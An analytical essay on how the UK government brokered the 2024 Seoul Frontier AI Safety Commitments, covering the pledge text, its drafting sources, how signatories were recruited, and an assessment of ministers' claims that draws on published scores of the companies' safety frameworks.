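# How the UK government brokered the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

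## What did the companies promise at Seoul, and who asked them to?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary, legally non-binding pledges about the most advanced AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as signatories. Each company promised to assess the severe risks its models might pose, decide in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and publish a "safety framework" explaining how it would stay below that level.

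Nine of the sixteen companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two are from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and two are from South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics). Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it "a world first" for so many leading firms from so many places to accept the same commitments. Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025: Nvidia and Magic, both American, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025).

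### The department and the two summits

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for the pledges on the British side. Sunak created it in February 2023, with Michelle Donelan as its first secretary of state. According to Times Higher Education's *Michelle Donelan to lead new science department in UK government* (2023), this gave science a seat in Cabinet, whereas before it had only a junior minister. DSIT no longer exists. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026 divided its functions among other departments.

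The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and that governments should address it together. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models. Kyle (2025), by then the secretary of state, told a Commons committee that it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a statement to Parliament a week after the summit, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), DSIT welcomed the companies' commitments at Bletchley to work with AISI on pre-deployment testing, in which the institute examines a model before its public release.

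The Seoul meeting grew out of the Bletchley summit. On the first day at Bletchley, South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). In April 2024, the British government announced in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) that ministers would now meet in person. Imran Shafi, DSIT's director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the British preparations.

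On 21 May Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired a session of national leaders by video link, with a few heads of industry attending. The next day Donelan and Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean science minister, co-chaired a meeting of ministers in Seoul. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was therefore announced as a signatory on 21 May, when its government was not invited to take part.

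### The text in order

The commitments are roughly a thousand words long. The official version is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, has a plain-text copy from September 2024 under the same title.

Only one duty has a deadline. Companies are to show how they have met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) records that France later set that summit for 10 and 11 February 2025 in Paris. Some firms already had such frameworks. METR, a non-profit that specialises in evaluating AI models, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These three developers' frameworks inspired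 the pledges, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

Then comes a list of "current best practices" which the companies say they will implement:

- red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model;
- working "toward" information sharing;
- cybersecurity and protection against insiders, so that nobody steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and that let whoever copies them run it);
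- incentives for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- tools that let users tell whether audio or images came from an AI;
- public reports on what a model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it;
- research on the risks AI poses to society;
- the use of frontier AI on "the world's greatest challenges".

Some of these are things a security team could check off, and the last is closer to an aspiration. None has a deadline.

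The eight numbered paragraphs fall under three outcomes, with five under Outcome 1, on managing risk. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, and also consider test results from outside the company.

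Paragraph II introduces thresholds, on which the rest depends. A threshold is the point at which a severe risk from a model, "unless adequately mitigated", becomes intolerable. Companies set their own thresholds, track how close each model is to them, explain how they chose them, and give concrete examples of situations that would count as intolerable. A note at the end of the text lets them define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether the model has breached it. One company may therefore set its threshold by what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, and another by the danger that remains with them on, which would make the two thresholds hard to compare. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

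Under paragraph III, each company describes the safeguards it will use to keep risk within the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or securing its weights. Under paragraph IV, the company needs explicit procedures for when a model reaches a threshold anyway, and it may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The strongest commitment in the document is that, "in the extreme", companies will agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds. The next day, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan described thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", which is narrower than what the companies signed because it leaves out development. Paragraph V commits the companies to keep investing in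 all of these measures as the science improves.

Outcome 2 has a single paragraph, VI, in which companies promise to hold themselves accountable internally by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the commitments in the first five paragraphs. Outcome 3 covers openness to outsiders. In paragraph VII, companies promise to report publicly on how they are implementing the pledges, with exceptions. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain what part, if any, governments, academics, civil society and the public play in checking their risk assessments and their adherence to the framework.

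### A model that crosses a threshold

Suppose Alder, an invented company based in Seattle, worries that its next model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Its safety framework describes a planning exercise as a substitute for the real task. Volunteers with no laboratory training, using a search engine, complete 10 per cent of the steps. Alder declares that the risk would be intolerable, unless adequately mitigated, if volunteers using its model completed more than 40 per cent.

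Alder chooses both the exercise and the figure. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including the American government "as appropriate", and it has to explain the choice in its framework. No outside body approves the result. The law firm Freshfields reads the commitments the same way in its note to clients, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), which says that risks are intolerable when the company deems them so.

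Halfway through training, the volunteers reach 28 per cent. Alder records the score because it has promised to monitor how close the model is getting to its threshold. With the finished model, they reach 46 per cent. Alder's own staff run the test and interpret the score, though the company might also bring in an independent evaluator. Crossing 40 per cent does not by itself stop the release. Alder trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and repeats the test. If the score falls to 12 per cent, Alder can conclude that the remaining risk is below its threshold and sell the model. If the volunteers find ways round the refusals and still reach 43 per cent, Alder has promised to hold the model back. If nothing it tries lowers the score, it has promised to abandon the model.

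Alder has promised to tell the public how it is implementing its framework. It can leave out details of the exercise that would help an attacker, but it should share those with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate". The eight paragraphs don't oblige it to tell anyone that a particular model scored 46, or set a deadline for doing so. Alder could also decide that 40 per cent was too cautious and raise the threshold to 60, provided it published its reasons.

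*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise to halt as a strong commitment made in advance, one that "ensures" preventing an emergency comes before commercial pressure. The wording of the promise is strong on its own, but "ensures" overstates it, because the company under commercial pressure also sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

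### How much room the wording leaves

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered paragraphs. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, the advice companies take from governments on thresholds, and the private sharing of sensitive information. Each time, the company decides what is appropriate. Companies "will" set out thresholds, but the thresholds "should" reflect outside advice, and companies "should" share what they cannot publish. Nearly all the clauses that involve governments use the weaker "should". Paragraph VIII is looser still, because the words "if at all" allow a company to comply by stating that no outsiders are involved in its risk assessments.

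The companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted this exception on the day of the announcement. The commitments don't name anyone to weigh disclosure against the societal benefit, so that judgment falls to the company whose secrets are at stake. There is a reasonable case for some exception, since a full account of how a model fails a weapons test could itself be dangerous, but the exception for commercial information is harder to defend on safety grounds.

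Companies may also change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs as the science develops, if they give reasons in a public update. In a statement the UK government published with the announcement, Anna Makanju of OpenAI said her company was glad to endorse this emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". Methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were new in 2024, and a permanent threshold might soon have been based on the wrong measure. But the clause also allows a company to raise its threshold because a rival has released a similar model, and it sets no minimum standard for revised frameworks.

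The definition of frontier AI adds another uncertainty, because the commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory a year behind the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model, and so nothing to assess. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* noted that the commitments also omit companies' internal use of their own models. The text uses "deploy" throughout without defining it. The post also made the more basic point that the pledges do not settle where thresholds should lie or whether a given safeguard is good enough, though it conceded that both are hard to write commitments about.

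The text does not provide for a monitor, regular reports to the two host governments, or penalties. A company that missed the deadline would face only whatever criticism others chose to make.

### Home governments

The text defines a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. By that definition, the United States is home government to nine of the original sixteen companies, the Emirates and South Korea to two each, and Canada, France and China to one each. Britain is home government to none of them, nor to any of the four later signatories. The commitments list only "Google", whose headquarters are in California, but the press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind", and DeepMind is in London. Someone who treated DeepMind as a separate organisation could argue that Britain was its home government, though the published list gives that argument little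 support.

No clause gives the summit's hosts a role of their own, so Britain's position has to be inferred from the definition of home governments. The numbered paragraphs mention home governments four times, as possible evaluators, as advisers on thresholds, as parties to international agreements that thresholds should respect, and as recipients of information too sensitive to publish. South Korea could expect to be the home government for Naver and Samsung. Britain had helped to secure all sixteen signatures but was home government to none of the signatories, so under the text it could read only the published frameworks, like any member of the public.

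The UK government could have a further role only if a company or another government invited it. "Trusted actors" is an open category, and a company was free to include DSIT or AISI in it. Paragraph I also mentions evaluations by bodies that home governments "deem appropriate", so the US government, which had signed an AI safety agreement with the UK that April, could have put AISI forward. Neither route gave Britain any rights, and no clause promises a government access to a model. AISI's claim to test models before release rested on what companies had said at Bletchley six months earlier.

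Paragraph II did give the British government a slower way to influence the companies' thresholds, through its line on international agreements. On 22 May, 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which set the aim of developing shared thresholds for severe risks. The home governments of all sixteen companies except Zhipu.ai signed it. If that work led to an agreement, Britain would have helped draft it, and those fifteen companies "should" align their own thresholds with it.

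## How were the pledges drafted and the companies signed up?

No full public account of the negotiations seems to exist, at least in English. No official or company appears to have said who wrote the first draft, which clauses the companies disputed or which companies refused to sign. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister at DSIT, told the House of Commons on 23 May 2024 what the companies had promised, but not how the government had persuaded them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the commitments to the summits' format and regular schedule. Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the British preparations, so this is close to an insider's explanation, though a very general one.

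The wording is easier to trace than the talks, because much of it adapts documents that were already public.

### Where the wording came from

According to Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR developed an early version of the central idea, thresholds backed by a promise to stop, in the first months of 2023, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. Painter is METR's policy director and so has an interest in crediting METR, but the account is consistent with the dates in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which puts the first such policy in September 2023. Painter writes that the Seoul text committed companies to "a very similar set of ideas".

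Google DeepMind's framework probably had the least influence on the text of the three company frameworks that came before the commitments. On 20 May, the day before the announcement, Lue (2024) wrote in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* that the company had "recently introduced the first version" as a contribution to the discussions. Unless DSIT had seen a draft, the framework came too late to be much of a model.

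The list of "current best practices" has a different origin, the voluntary commitments that several leading companies made to the White House in July 2023. When the UK government announced the Seoul pledges, it named these commitments as a forerunner, along with the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. Before the Bletchley summit, DSIT asked frontier companies to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October 2023 it issued the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain. According to DSIT, many leading companies had committed that July to six of the guide's nine "processes", and seven of the eight items in the Seoul list match these six. The eighth, on the world's greatest challenges, is not about managing risk, so it fell outside the guide's scope.

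DSIT suggested two processes of its own, but less of them made it into the Seoul text. The text omits controls on training data, and in place of monitoring for misuse it has only a line that risk assessments should consider foreseeable misuse.

The remaining process, which DSIT listed first, was "responsible capability scaling", the department's name for the approach in Anthropic's policy and others like it. DSIT called the guide a "potential menu" and said the government was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". The request for policies still worked. *On the UK Summit*, a blog post written after Bletchley, found that the biggest developers had all published one, "even Meta", and counted this among the summit's areas of real substance.

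Between the summits, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based in Oxford, wrote *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. The paper advised the organisers to get companies to commit to capability-based thresholds and to following their own policies, and to bring in more companies from outside Britain and the United States. All of this happened at Seoul. The paper also called for companies to bring updated policies to every summit, and suggested annual commentaries by independent experts. The Seoul text sets one publication deadline and does not require commentaries.

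GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that some of its staff were seconded to DSIT and AISI that year, which would have been an easy way to get GovAI's proposals into the pledges. But the report does not date the secondments or establish that GovAI wrote the pledges. Its summary of the year's policy work mentions attending the Seoul summit and writing about the summit series, but not drafting.

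### From a menu to a promise

DSIT's own guide is the best evidence that British officials were heavily involved in the drafting. The Seoul commitments repeat its definition of frontier AI almost word for word. The guide's chapter on responsible capability scaling sets out seven practices, starting with risk assessment and going on to thresholds, safeguards, pausing, sharing information with governments, and accountability. The eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments cover nearly the same topics in nearly the same order, though individual clauses changed a good deal.

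| Subject | DSIT's guide, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halting | Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed safeguards | Do not develop or deploy at all if no safeguard can keep risk below the threshold | Firmer duty, narrower trigger |
| Testing a threshold | Make it specific enough that "multiple observers" would agree whether a model had met it | "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" | Weakened |
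| Telling governments | Inform the authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment | Share unpublished details with trusted actors, "as appropriate" | Weakened |
| Outside checks | Include ways for outsiders to verify that the company follows its policy, such as independent audits | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved | Weakened |
| International agreements | Nothing in the chapter | Thresholds "should align" with agreements the home government has joined | New |

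The comparison is a little unfair to the later text, because it is much harder for officials to get sixteen companies to sign a list of practices than to list ideal ones in a guide that binds nobody. A clause that companies have publicly promised to follow may still be worth more than a stronger one in a guide.

The Seoul text does weaken notification, though. Under the 2023 practice Alder, the invented company from the biological weapons example, would have told the authorities when its volunteers reached 46 per cent, and again before it released the model. Under the Seoul text it has no clear duty to do either. The halting clause is also less of an advance than it looks. Under the guide, a company would pause if the safeguards it had specified beforehand were not in place. Under the Seoul text, it can carry on with any safeguards it judges sufficient, and its absolute promise to halt applies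 only when no safeguards work.

The guide refers to "relevant government authorities", defined broadly enough to include any national body with a suitable mandate, so AISI could have qualified. The Seoul text mostly replaced this with "home governments", which left Britain out. Perhaps the American companies or the US government insisted on the change, or perhaps the broader phrase was unworkable with signatories from China and the Emirates. There is no public evidence either way.

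### The spring of 2024

Few of the steps can be dated. In April, when the two governments confirmed the plans for Seoul, the UK government said that a small number of industry leaders would be invited to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises. The invitation gave the companies an occasion to offer something new, but the announcement is not evidence that talks on a text had begun.

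On 14 May Donelan met more than 50 senior business representatives at an event held by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. According to techUK (2024), she said she wanted the discussion to shape the government's approach to the summit. The panel discussed announcements expected at Seoul, and techUK's account highlights the scientific report on AI safety but does not mention any company pledges. Members asked for a conversation that went beyond the safety of advanced models to matters such as mutual recognition of standards. The event looks like a general consultation with British industry, and it was very late to be negotiating a text that sixteen companies signed a week later.

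The work was probably almost done before the summit began. The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), written by a reporter who attended, said that the summit's main agreements "were all pieced together before it started". But just before the summit, Donelan told Bloomberg (2024) that "there will be some agreements that we broker" and that Britain would ask companies to "go even further" on building safety into their releases. The Guardian's version is more believable because the press release of 21 May carried statements from representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories, and DSIT could hardly have recruited the companies and collected the quotations in a day.

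### How sixteen companies became twenty

Eight of the sixteen companies had already agreed at Bletchley to deepen access to their future models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which called that earlier list "Western-centric". By the spring, what they had agreed to was in dispute, but they were used to dealing with the British government. DSIT's harder job was recruiting the other eight, especially those outside North America.

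Of the efforts to sign up companies, only the approach to China is documented in much detail. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reported that the "creators" of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they had realised that the pledges needed support from the second great AI power. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, did not say how many companies they approached, or whether these creators were British officials, Korean officials or somebody else. The only Chinese company to sign was Zhipu.ai, then third in market share among Chinese firms supplying language models to businesses.

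It is unclear why the others held back, though Singer thought it was not necessarily for lack of interest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that resembled the Seoul text, in places word for word. The domestic version covered red-teaming and transparency but was not built around red lines. Singer suggested that red lines might look too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. If Chinese companies already had this concern in May, the thresholds, which were the most important part of the British text, would have put them off. This is a guess, but it is consistent with what they signed later.

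For the Emirati organisations, Mistral AI and xAI, the only sources are the statements in the press release, which has none from Mistral. Kiril Evtimov of G42 said his company was proud to join the coalition. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, spoke of joining the other companies "here in Seoul" and repeated the institute's commitment to open-sourcing its language models. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said the pledges helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", though the release proposed none. None of them said who had asked them to sign. The French and Emirati governments both took part in the summit and could have made introductions, but there is no record that they did.

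How the four later companies came to sign is just as unclear. DSIT added them to the list on its website on 7 February 2025, after a Labour government had replaced Sunak's, bringing the total to twenty. The department did not reply when MLex asked for comment. Ten days earlier Singer had urged more Chinese firms to sign at the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.ai were among the four, but DeepSeek was not. The other two were American, and neither was an obvious frontier developer. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, and Magic was a start-up trying to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. The deadline for safety frameworks had not moved, so taken literally it gave the four companies three days to produce theirs.

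### South Korea's share

The press release gives two versions of who made the pledges. In its summary, the UK and South Korea "have secured commitment" from the companies, which presents the pledges as the governments' work and the companies as agreeing to them. Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean minister, instead treated the companies as the authors, welcoming commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two countries.

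Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, supported the first version, thanking both governments for "developing a framework". The text's similarity to DSIT's guide also supports it. Lee may have been courteous to companies whose cooperation he wanted, or the nuance may have come from translation. Neither version distinguishes the UK government's work from South Korea's. Since the text draws on earlier British work and Naver and Samsung are Korean, a reasonable guess is that Britain led the drafting and South Korea helped to bring in its own companies, but no published document confirms this.

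South Korea also had its own corporate agreement, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Fourteen companies, six Korean and eight foreign, signed it on 22 May, promising efforts towards "responsible AI development, advancement, and benefit sharing". Six of the fourteen had not signed the safety commitments, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, and at least four of those must have been Korean, since Naver and Samsung were the only Korean companies to sign the commitments the day before. Few Korean companies build frontier models, but a much wider range of companies could sign the business pledge because it covered developing AI and sharing its benefits as well as responsibility.

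Each host seems to have secured the agreement it cared about most. For the British delegation, the safety commitments were "the big ticket", and it promoted them with a comment from Sunak and the offer of an interview with Donelan. The business pledge was a significant part of what the Korean delegation had achieved, though the English-language press almost ignored it. The Guardian's reporter guessed that the British focus on frontier AI had "slightly short-changed" the Korean technology sector, and that the business pledge made up for it.

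### What Britain had to bargain with

Britain had very little to threaten the companies with. It was not proposing a law, and Donelan told Bloomberg that any legislation would be out of date by the time it took effect. On the day of the announcement, she did say that the summits could help shape British legislation (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*), but that would not have worried a company much when deciding whether to sign. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

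Other governments were more of a threat. The European Union had just passed its AI Act, and some American states and cities had passed narrower laws. Companies facing a growing number of different rules had reason to want a single international standard that they had helped to write. Nick Clegg of Meta said in the press release that he looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives", and Lue warned on DeepMind's behalf against "a patchwork of national testing and governance regimes". These statements don't prove why either company signed, but they suggest that Britain was offering something they wanted.

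The UK government could also offer companies publicity. The Guardian's reporter thought the summit's main achievement was to provide a hard deadline and a place to announce success, which "gave everyone a motivation to sign up". A company that stayed away would have been missing from a list that included its rivals. The list was also flattering for the less famous signatories, because the press release described the sixteen as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". It named Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in its opening lines, giving them equal billing with Google and OpenAI.

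Signing also required little new from the leading companies, which already had frameworks and had made most of the best-practice promises to the White House. The companies without a framework took on more, but they could choose their own thresholds. The UK government had so little leverage that it probably could not have got the notification and audit clauses of its 2023 guide into the text. Without an earlier draft, it is impossible to say whether it tried.

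## Were the government's claims for the pledges justified?

On the day of the announcement, Sunak claimed that the commitments were "a world first", that they would "ensure" transparency and accountability, and that they set a precedent for global standards. Donelan told the Financial Times that the voluntary agreements reached at the previous summit, at Bletchley, had been working. If she was right, there was less reason to worry that the new pledges were voluntary too. The "world first" claim is the most defensible of these, while the claim that the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability was wrong from the start.

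### A "world first"

Sunak's claim was about how many leading companies "from so many different parts of the globe" had accepted the same commitments, and on that narrow reading he seems to have been right. The Seoul commitments were not the first voluntary pledges on AI safety, and the Associated Press described them as "a fresh pledge", but earlier groups of companies were less varied. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, told MPs that the UK had invited nine developers to its session on testing: the seven that first made the White House commitments, plus Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. All nine signed up, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Infosecurity Magazine's count of eight apparently leaves out xAI. Eight of the nine were American and one was French. Seoul added two Korean companies, two Emirati, one Canadian,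 one Chinese and another American.

The biggest change since Bletchley was that a Chinese company signed. Clifford said officials had decided early on to limit the Bletchley testing session to "like-minded" countries. The testing was intrusive, and Chinese and Western developers did not serve customers in each other's markets. Six months later, Zhipu.ai accepted the same written pledges as OpenAI.

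The content of the commitments was less new. The thresholds and the promise to halt came from policies that a few companies already had, and most of the best practices came from the White House list. The new part was a promise by companies without a safety framework to publish one by a set date. When DSIT told Computer Weekly that the commitments were "a historic first", it left out Sunak's qualification about geography and so claimed more than he had.

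The geographic spread also looked better on the day than it did later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, listed six signatories that had not published a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, and the later signatories MiniMax and 01.ai. That includes every Chinese signatory, and both of the companies that the British press release named in its opening lines. Of the five original signatories from Asia and the Middle East, only G42 and Naver had a framework for the paper to assess. (It does not account for Samsung or IBM.)

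The press release described the sixteen signatories as the world's most significant AI companies. This was already generous in May 2024, since Alibaba was missing, and it looked worse once DeepSeek became famous. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has signed, according to Stelling and colleagues.

### "Transparency and accountability"

Sunak said the commitments "ensure" that the leading companies will provide "transparency and accountability" on their plans for safe AI. The commitments cannot ensure this because they are voluntary. They also let companies decide what to withhold and include no penalty for those that publish nothing.

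Critics made this point the same week. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what was dangerous and what to do about it. TechRepublic quoted her as saying that establishing norms was welcome, "but now you need some teeth to it", by which she meant regulation and institutions able to draw the line on behalf of the people affected. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told TechRepublic that he had seen no mention of consequences. Fortune (2024) likewise wrote that without strict legal provisions the conversations would "only go so far".

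The pledge to publish was still more concrete than most summit outcomes, because anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had a framework on its website. But a framework with no substance would pass that check as easily as a serious one, and in May 2024 few outsiders were reading the existing frameworks closely enough to notice the difference.

The pledges also had respectable supporters. The UK government printed 22 endorsements in its press release, besides the statements from ministers. Thirteen came from signatories and another from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the signatories had founded. The remaining eight came from academics, think tanks and non-profits. The government chose whom to quote, so the list is poor evidence of what experts in general thought, but some of the arguments in it are worth taking seriously:

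- Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and called the commitments "an important step forward". He also said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".
- Ben Garfinkel, director of GovAI, expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.
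- Beth Barnes, founder of METR, said it was vital to get international agreement on "red lines", and was excited that many parties had agreed to set them out.
- Dan Hendrycks, speaking as an adviser to xAI, said they established that the major companies agreed on "basic safety standards", and he too expected regulation to follow.

None of the four said that the pledges would ensure anything. Bengio and Hendrycks treated them as a step towards rules. Bennett was asking for something close to that, but put more weight on what was missing. There is a gap in the reasoning of Barnes's statement, because she wanted international agreement on where the red lines should be, but the companies agreed that each would draw its own.

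Most of these supporters had some connection to the project. METR had developed an early version of the thresholds idea, GovAI had urged the organisers to seek commitments of this kind, and Bengio sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce that became AISI. They probably meant what they said and knew the subject better than most, but they were not impartial.

### What the published frameworks contain

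Garfinkel's expectation is the easiest to test, because Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to judge whether individual companies were doing enough. They assessed the twelve frameworks that signatories had published against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

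For each criterion, a framework that doesn't mention the subject scores 0 per cent, one that barely acknowledges it scores 10, one that covers it moderately well scores 50, and an exemplary one scores 100. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

Alder, the invented company with the biological weapons test, shows how demanding this is. Its threshold of 40 per cent of the steps would count as a measurable indicator of risk. The criteria also include a risk tolerance, which is the amount of harm the company is willing to accept, expressed for example as the probability of a given number of deaths. Alder never stated one, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 40 per cent is cautious or reckless.

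The real companies scored badly. The table gives their overall scores and their scores in the two areas closest to Sunak's claim: risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, and governance, which includes oversight and transparency.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
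| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance. Much of the shortfall in governance therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. In risk analysis, such a company would score only 28 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet has a good method.

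These scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which never asked for an executive risk officer or an internal audit, for instance. The paper describes its benchmark as aspirational. The scores also cover only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a terse framework could do worse than a careless one with a long document. They depend on judgement too. Another assessment by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind the same 20 per cent but Meta only 5 per cent. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced the policy in the table with a new version in February 2026.

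Some findings do bear directly on the Seoul text, though. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Under the commitments, it should have been possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. The paper also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, despite promising at Seoul to explain changes publicly. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. It released the model without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

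Sunak was partly right about transparency. Three developers had frameworks before Seoul and twelve signatories had them by the time of the assessment, though some might have written one anyway. The case for accountability is much weaker. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks' vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions or establish whether it had kept its word. They thought the documents might be better understood as tools for companies' own use. The public can now read far more about companies' plans than it could in May 2024, but it still can't do much of the judging Garfinkel hoped for.

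### A "precedent for global standards"

Like the Seoul commitments, later rules in the European Union and California centre on a document in which the company explains how it will manage severe risks. Stelling and colleagues describe both sets of rules.

The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation.

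Some documentary evidence supports a link. Stelling and colleagues write that legislation uses the companies' frameworks "as a source and point of reference". This is evidence that the frameworks influenced the law, but not necessarily that Seoul did. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023, before the summit, so legislators in the EU or California could have taken the idea from it without reading the Seoul commitments. The EU had also settled the text of the AI Act before the summit, so only the Code could have drawn on the commitments.

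The better argument for Seoul is that, by getting more companies to write frameworks, it may have made a legal requirement to have one look normal and easy to comply with. This seems likely and would be one of the pledges' more important effects, but there is no direct evidence for it. The new EU and California rules also go beyond the Seoul text where critics found it weakest. In the EU, a regulator receives the frameworks, and California's rules include fines and cover internal use.

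The closest textual match is the Chinese companies' domestic commitments of December 2024, which Singer compared with the Seoul text. The shared wording is hard to explain as coincidence, though parts of both texts could come from the White House commitments. But the Chinese companies left out the red lines, so the overlap is mostly with the less distinctive half of the Seoul text.

"Global standards" is an exaggeration while each company sets its own thresholds. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, said in an endorsement the British government published that thresholds "need to be interoperable" so that they protect people beyond a single company or country, but the commitments don't require this.

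### Had the Bletchley agreements been working?

The Bletchley summit produced more than one voluntary agreement. Donelan had a fair case if she meant the safety policies that companies published at the government's request. But the evidence was poor for the agreement on testing models before release, which ministers had boasted about most.

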